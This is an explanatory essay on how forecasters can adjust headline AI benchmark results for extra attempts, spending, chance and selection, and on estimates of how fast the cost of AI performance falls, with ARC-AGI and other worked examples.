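Moghadasi and Ghaderi's software checker catches missing fields, but it would accept a temperature of 999, even though real settings are rarely above 2. To catch a plausible false entry, someone has to rerun the test. For now, omissions seem to be the bigger problem, since the audit of twelve papers found many blanks and no false statements.

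### Whether standards change practice

There is little direct evidence that the new standards have changed what companies publish. The three reports that Reed and colleagues graded came out before STREAM, so they provide a baseline for comparison, but nobody appears to have graded later reports in the same way. Ghosh and colleagues observe that developers haven't widely adopted earlier forms that they had to fill in by hand.

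Older standards give some reason for optimism. McCaslin and colleagues consider the Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist, which the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2019, perhaps the most successful. A conference can require authors to complete a checklist before it considers their paper. Leaderboard organisers can set similar requirements, and Terminal-Bench's have required repeated trials, but nobody can impose such requirements on a company's launch post.

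Public scoring can also get companies to disclose more, at least for a while. The transparency index's average score rose from 37 in its first edition (2023) to 58 in its second (2024), largely because companies gave the researchers information they hadn't published before. Much of that gain had disappeared by 2025, though changes to the index make the size of the drop hard to judge.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that leaderboards accept a file of settings and costs with each score and show which items are missing. A benchmark's maintainers could do this without any AI company's agreement. Developers who wanted a place on the leaderboard would then have to complete the file or let readers see what they left out.

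## Changing a forecast after a new result

People who forecast AI progress have to decide how much each new result should change their minds. The headline gain is a poor guide, because part of it may come from extra attempts, extra spending or luck. A forecaster can strip those out and then judge what is left, in five steps:

1. Restate the new score as one attempt per task.
2. Estimate what the old model would have scored at the same cost.
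3. Work out how much of the remaining gain chance could explain.
4. Allow for selection, such as a company publishing the best of several versions.
5. Ask how much likelier the gain is if AI is progressing fast than if it is progressing slowly.

### A worked case

Suppose a company announces a model that scores 85% on a benchmark where its old model scored 60%. According to the small print, the 85% came from a majority vote over 16 attempts, at $20 per task. With one attempt, at $1.25 per task, the new model scored 76%. The old model scored its 60% with one attempt, at $0.50 per task, and its score rises 6 points for every tenfold increase in cost.

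The old model would have scored about 62% at $1.25 (60 + 6 × log10(2.5) = 62.4). The headline gain of 25 points therefore has three parts.

| Source of the gain | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Spending $1.25 per task instead of $0.50 | 2.4 |
| The new model itself, at equal cost | 13.6 |
| Voting over 16 attempts | 9.0 |

The forecaster could also compare the models at $20. The old model would score about 70% there, so the gain would be 15 points. The two estimates are close, but the one at $1.25 is safer because nobody has tested the old model near $20, and its score might level off at a much lower cost.

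If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 4.2 points, and the 95% range for the new model's lead is about 5 to 22 points. This range ignores any error in the old model's slope, but that error matters little over such a short distance. If the old model gained 12 points per tenfold increase instead of 6, the new model's lead would be 11 points instead of 14.

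Suppose the company tested three versions of the new model and published the best. If the three were equally good, the best would beat their average by 0.85 standard errors, or about 2.5 points, through luck alone. That leaves a gain of 11 points. Companies seldom say how many versions they tested, so a forecaster usually has to try a few plausible numbers and see whether the conclusion changes.

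### How strongly the gain favours fast progress

The last step uses Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this gain if progress is fast, divided by the probability of seeing it if progress is slow. To calculate it, the forecaster has to say what each view predicts. Suppose that under fast progress a new release typically gains 15 points at equal cost, and under slow progress it gains 5. Releases vary, so individual gains have a standard deviation of 5 points around those averages. Adding the chance error in the measurement gives a variance of 43 (4.24² + 5²). If the gains follow a bell curve, then:

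likelihood ratio = exp((15 − 5) × (gain − 10) ÷ 43)

The table starts from a 50% chance that progress is fast. A gain of 10 points, halfway between the two predictions, gives a ratio of 1 and leaves that chance at 50%.

| Reading of the result | Gain | Likelihood ratio | Chance that progress is fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headline | 25 points | 33 | 97% |
| One attempt, equal cost | 13.6 | 2.3 | 70% |
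| Also allowing for the best of three versions | 11.1 | 1.3 | 56% |

Someone who took the headline at face value would be nearly certain of fast progress. The corrected result is weak evidence for it, even though the gain is well outside the range of chance. The significance test only rules out the idea that the new model is no better than the old one, and both views of progress already predicted an improvement.

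The updated forecast also depends on the initial one. A forecaster who began with a 20% chance of fast progress would move to 37% on the second reading, not 70%.

Telling the two views apart takes several releases, because testing the same model on more benchmarks adds only limited evidence. If enough tests showed that the model's true gain was exactly 13.6 points, the likelihood ratio would rise from 2.3 to 4.2 and no further, since one unusually good release can happen even when progress is slow. Multiplying the ratios from five benchmarks would wrongly give 67 by counting the same good release five times.

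The predictions of 15 and 5 points are invented, and a real forecaster might defend quite different ones. Most of the value of the exercise comes from writing the predictions down before the result comes out, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a gain was what you would expect from fast progress.

### Turning a cost gap into years

Some results are impressive mainly because they were expensive, as when OpenAI's o3 preview spent about a thousand times what a person would charge for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. The question for a forecaster is then how long the same score will take to become affordable. If prices fall by a constant factor each year:

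years = log(cost ratio) ÷ log(yearly price fall)

In his January 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord used Epoch AI's estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of 3 a year and that the price of computing fell by a factor of 1.4 a year. Together, these cut costs by a factor of about 4 a year, so a 1,000-fold gap takes about five years to close.

Later estimates of the price fall are higher. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) cites a November 2025 estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) summarises an Epoch AI report that put the factor at 13.

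| Price fall per year | Estimate | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times | Ord | 5.0 |
| 5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 4.3 |
| 10 times | Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 3.0 |
| 13 times | Roodman and Bye | 2.7 |

The uncertainty within one estimate can be as large as the differences between estimates. Ord warned that Epoch AI's factor of 3 was rough and came from training, so it might not apply to inference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a newer estimate, from Gundlach and colleagues, that algorithmic improvements cut inference prices by a factor of 3.22 a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. Combined with Ord's factor of 1.4 for hardware, that estimate implies that closing a 1,000-fold gap would take 4.6 years, or between 3.1 and 9.0 years across the interval.

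The formula also assumes that prices fall at a constant rate, but Roodman and Bye found that they fall fastest at the start. When a model first reaches a given score, the cost of matching it is falling at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors catch up. If the rate slows steadily between those two figures over two years and then stays at 4.7-fold, a tenfold gap would close in 7 months, instead of the 11 implied by a constant 13-fold a year. A 1,000-fold gap would take 2.7 years either way, and a 10,000-fold gap would take 4.2 years instead of 3.6.

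Converting points to years is riskier than converting dollars to years, because it requires dividing by the slope of the old model's curve. In the worked case, the old model would need $232 per task to reach 76%, or 186 times the new model's cost. If prices fall 13-fold a year, that ratio equals two years of price falls. But if the old model gained 12 points per tenfold increase in spending instead of 6, the ratio would be only 9, or ten months. The same uncertainty in the slope changed the gain by only 2 or 3 points.

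### How Ord's forecast turned out

On January 21, 2025, Ord's best guess was that AI systems would beat the o3 preview's score of about 88% on ARC-AGI-1, at human-level cost, in less than six years.

It took at most a year and a half. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports a verified score of 89.0% at $0.02 per puzzle for a model dated July 31, 2026. That price is 1/150 of the $3 Ord thought a person would charge and 1/250 of ARC Prize's own figure of $5.

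As worded, Ord's forecast was correct, since 18 months is less than six years. But his reasoning implied about five years, which was far too long. For a 1,000-fold gap to close in 18 months, the price has to fall by a factor of at least 100 a year. The fall from $4,560 per puzzle, in the preview's most expensive run, to 2 cents is a factor of more than 2,000 a year.

That last figure is exaggerated, because the expensive run used 1,024 attempts that added few points. A better starting point is the preview's cheaper run, which scored 75.7% at $26 per puzzle. The DeepSeek model beat that score even at its lowest effort setting, with 84.0%. The cost per puzzle therefore fell from $26 to 2 cents in 19 months, or by a factor of about 90 per year. This is close to the factor of 75 that Roodman and Bye found for scores that a model has only just reached, so ARC-AGI-1 may be less unusual than it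 looks.

There are reasons to discount the 2-cent score a little. The benchmark is old, so developers have had years to train for it. To test outside companies' models, ARC Prize also has to send the puzzles to their servers, where they could leak despite conditions meant to keep them private. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) warned that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and can be brittle elsewhere. But the DeepSeek model also scored 61.4% on the newer ARC-AGI-2 at 4 cents per puzzle, so memorised answers probably don't explain much of its success. Even if the true cost of solving such puzzles were a hundred times higher, it would be $2, still below the human price.

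Ord's mistake was to convert to years using a rate taken from training. A forecaster using a rate of 13 times a year would have done better but would still have expected to wait until late 2027.

### Why estimates of the price fall disagree

Published estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from about 2-fold to 900-fold a year. Most of the disagreement comes from measuring different prices.

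The fastest price declines come from tracking the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. Roodman and Bye did this on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. The price fell 16 to 19 times a year on mathematics and 7 to 10 times a year on games. In their main example, GPQA Diamond, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% for $0.30 per question in January 2025. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004. (They call the first model o3, but OpenAI released o3-mini on the date they give.) That 725-fold drop is equivalent to about 80-fold a year, six times their average, which makes the example a poor basis for extrapolation.

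The result of this method depends heavily on which score is chosen. Epoch AI had earlier found that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. For GPT-4's level on a set of PhD-level science questions, the factor was 40. Epoch AI later said that this analysis didn't account for reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to contamination, the leaking of benchmark questions into training data.

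Progress on office work has been less dramatic but still fast. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested 24 models on 690 workplace tasks and found that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 did better than GPT-4, the best model of 2024, at about a hundredth of the cost. Over two years, that means the cost fell by a factor of about 10 each year.

The price of a token has fallen much more slowly. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that input-token prices fell about 60-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026, which is a factor of about 2 per year. The comparison treats a token from GPT-3 and a token from Luna as the same product.

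The cost of an answer can fall even when the price per token rises. Epoch AI compared two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath. o4-mini, in April 2025, used 43 million output tokens, and GPT-5.2, in December, used 5 million. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold but the total cost fell only about threefold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled.

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to measure the price of a token at constant quality, the way statisticians do for computers. The study combines 21,024 listed prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. For each month, a regression separates how much of a model's price goes with its capability from how much goes with the date:

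log price = constant + β × capability + month effect

The month effects show how the price of a given capability changes. Between January 2025 and July 2026 they fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Following each model's own price would have shown a fall of only 7%, because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. Half of the total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026 the index showed no fall, though the interval for those months is wide.

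A fall of 40% a year is a factor of 1.7, and at that rate the formula gives more than 13 years for Ord's 1,000-fold gap. Results on ARC-AGI-1 have already shown that estimate to be far too long. This is partly because Zhu's index follows the whole range of models on sale, while a buyer who wants a particular score can switch to the cheapest model that reaches it. But even when Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a fixed capability, the price per token fell by a factor of just 1.6 to 2.3 a year. Differences in period and threshold, along with shorter answers, probably account for much of the rest of the discrepancy.

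### Same ranking, different price fall

The size of the price fall Zhu estimates also depends on which benchmarks are used to measure capability. Ten benchmarks place older and newer models on the same scale. Zhu could test nine of them for signs of contamination, and six behaved differently for models from different release years. This would happen if newer models had seen the questions, but other differences between the years could also explain it. Removing the six barely changed the order of the models (rank correlation 0.998), but it made the estimated price fall slower.

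| How Zhu allowed for error in the capability estimates | Yearly fall, all ten benchmarks | Yearly fall without the six |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method chosen in advance | 40% | 29% |
| Regression calibration, a standard correction | 53% | 30% |
| No allowance | 59% | 32% |

The change in the first row could be due to chance, but the changes in the other two could not. A price index depends on the distances between models on the scale, which can change even when the models' order stays the same. Two indices that rank models in the same order can therefore show different rates of progress, so a forecaster cannot confirm that the rates match by comparing rankings alone.

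### The price of a finished job

Companies ultimately pay for completed work. Zhu published a result on the price per completed task in August 2026 but withdrew it in the November version, which concludes that the data establish neither a fall nor a rise. One series rises by 0.31 log units a year, with an interval from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45. Two other series are just as uncertain.

The token counts came from one set of measurements in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to assume that each model had used the same number in every earlier month. The series also include only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI's report identified as the cheapest way to reach some score. They therefore can't be used to confirm or contradict the 13-fold yearly fall.

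The price of finished work will probably fall more slowly than the price of the AI because, as a reader commented on Roodman and Bye's post, real jobs also involve retries, checking and a person who signs off the result. Suppose a job takes $10 of computing and $10 of someone's time to review. If computing is 13 times cheaper a year later, it costs 77 cents and the whole job costs $10.77. The price of the AI has fallen by 92%, but the price of the job has fallen by only 46%. Further cuts in the price of computing can save at most another 77 cents per job unless the review gets cheaper too.

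Another commenter, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the fall in prices was due to investor subsidies, since AI companies have been running at a loss. If those subsidies grew over the period, the estimates overstate how much cheaper the technology itself has become.

A forecaster predicting when a particular score will become affordable should use the cheapest-model estimates, in which the price falls by a factor of perhaps 5 to 13 a year, and faster at the start. If the forecast is about jobs or company budgets, the forecaster should add the cost of checking and apply the price fall only to the computing.

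### When a result should raise a forecast

Adjusting for extra attempts and spending usually shrinks a reported gain. But some published scores are too low because the token budget was small or the harness limited the model, so a forecaster who looks only for inflated scores will end up too pessimistic about progress.

In July 2026, OpenAI did not understand why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness didn't keep the model's earlier reasoning between moves. When OpenAI turned on one setting that keeps this reasoning and another that condenses long conversations to fit the context window, the score tripled. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

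OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but customers can use the same settings. ARC Prize now also reports results from a harness that preserves reasoning and condenses long conversations.

A correction like this should raise a forecast's estimate of what models could already do in July, and so bring forward the date of any milestone. It isn't evidence that progress is faster. The estimated pace may even go down, because if Sol was better than its score, the next model's improvement over Sol was smaller than it looked.

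High cost is a weak reason to ignore a result when prices fall by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, because a tenfold cost gap then closes in about a year. Anyone who dismissed o3's 87.5% in December 2024 because each puzzle cost thousands of dollars was implicitly forecasting that the price would stay high.

For some users, cost hardly matters even at the start. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a set of long command-line tasks, the cost per solved task ranged from $19 for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 to $838 for GPT-6 Astra, which solved the most. An ordinary buyer would seriously consider the cheaper models. A criminal group after a large ransom, or a government that wants access to a rival's network, would readily pay $838 if only the best model could do the job. So would an AI company automating its own research, where a better training method could be worth millions. The company also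 pays the computing cost rather than the list price, though customers can't use the chips it sets aside for this work.

The first two steps of the procedure are a mistake in forecasts about those users, because an attacker can make 16 attempts and can often tell which one worked. In the worked case, the relevant score is the 85% at $20, or whatever the model would reach at $2,000, because the 76% at $1.25 understates the danger. The forecaster should still allow for chance and selection, which also affect the $20 score.

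### What is possible and what is affordable

These cases call for two forecasts: the date when an AI system can first do a task at any price, and the date when one can do it for less than a stated amount. The second date is the first plus the number of years the formula gives.

Suppose a model can now do a certain job for $2,000, counting only the computing. The table shows how long three users would wait.

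| User | Will pay | Gap to close | Wait at 13 times a year | Wait at 5 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-funded attacker | $50,000 | None | None | None |
| Company that pays a person for the job | $200 | 10-fold | 11 months | 17 months |
| Maker of a free app | $0.20 | 10,000-fold | 3.6 years | 5.7 years |

A single result often bears on only one of the two forecasts. DeepSeek's 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 showed almost nothing new about what is possible, because o3 had scored nearly as high in 2024, but it should have changed many people's views of what is affordable. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a September 2026 result that bears on what is possible instead. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 62.7% in a run that cost $26,000 in total. Someone who followed only runs under $10,000, the limit in the notes to ARC Prize's leaderboard, would have missed it.

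Both kinds of forecast need to name the benchmark and its version, the score, the number of attempts, the highest cost per task and the date, so that someone else can check them later. Ord gave most of these, so readers can tell that he was too cautious. His "less than 6 years" was weaker because success in the first month would have counted the same as success in the last. A probability for each year would have shown how surprised he should be by success after 18 months.
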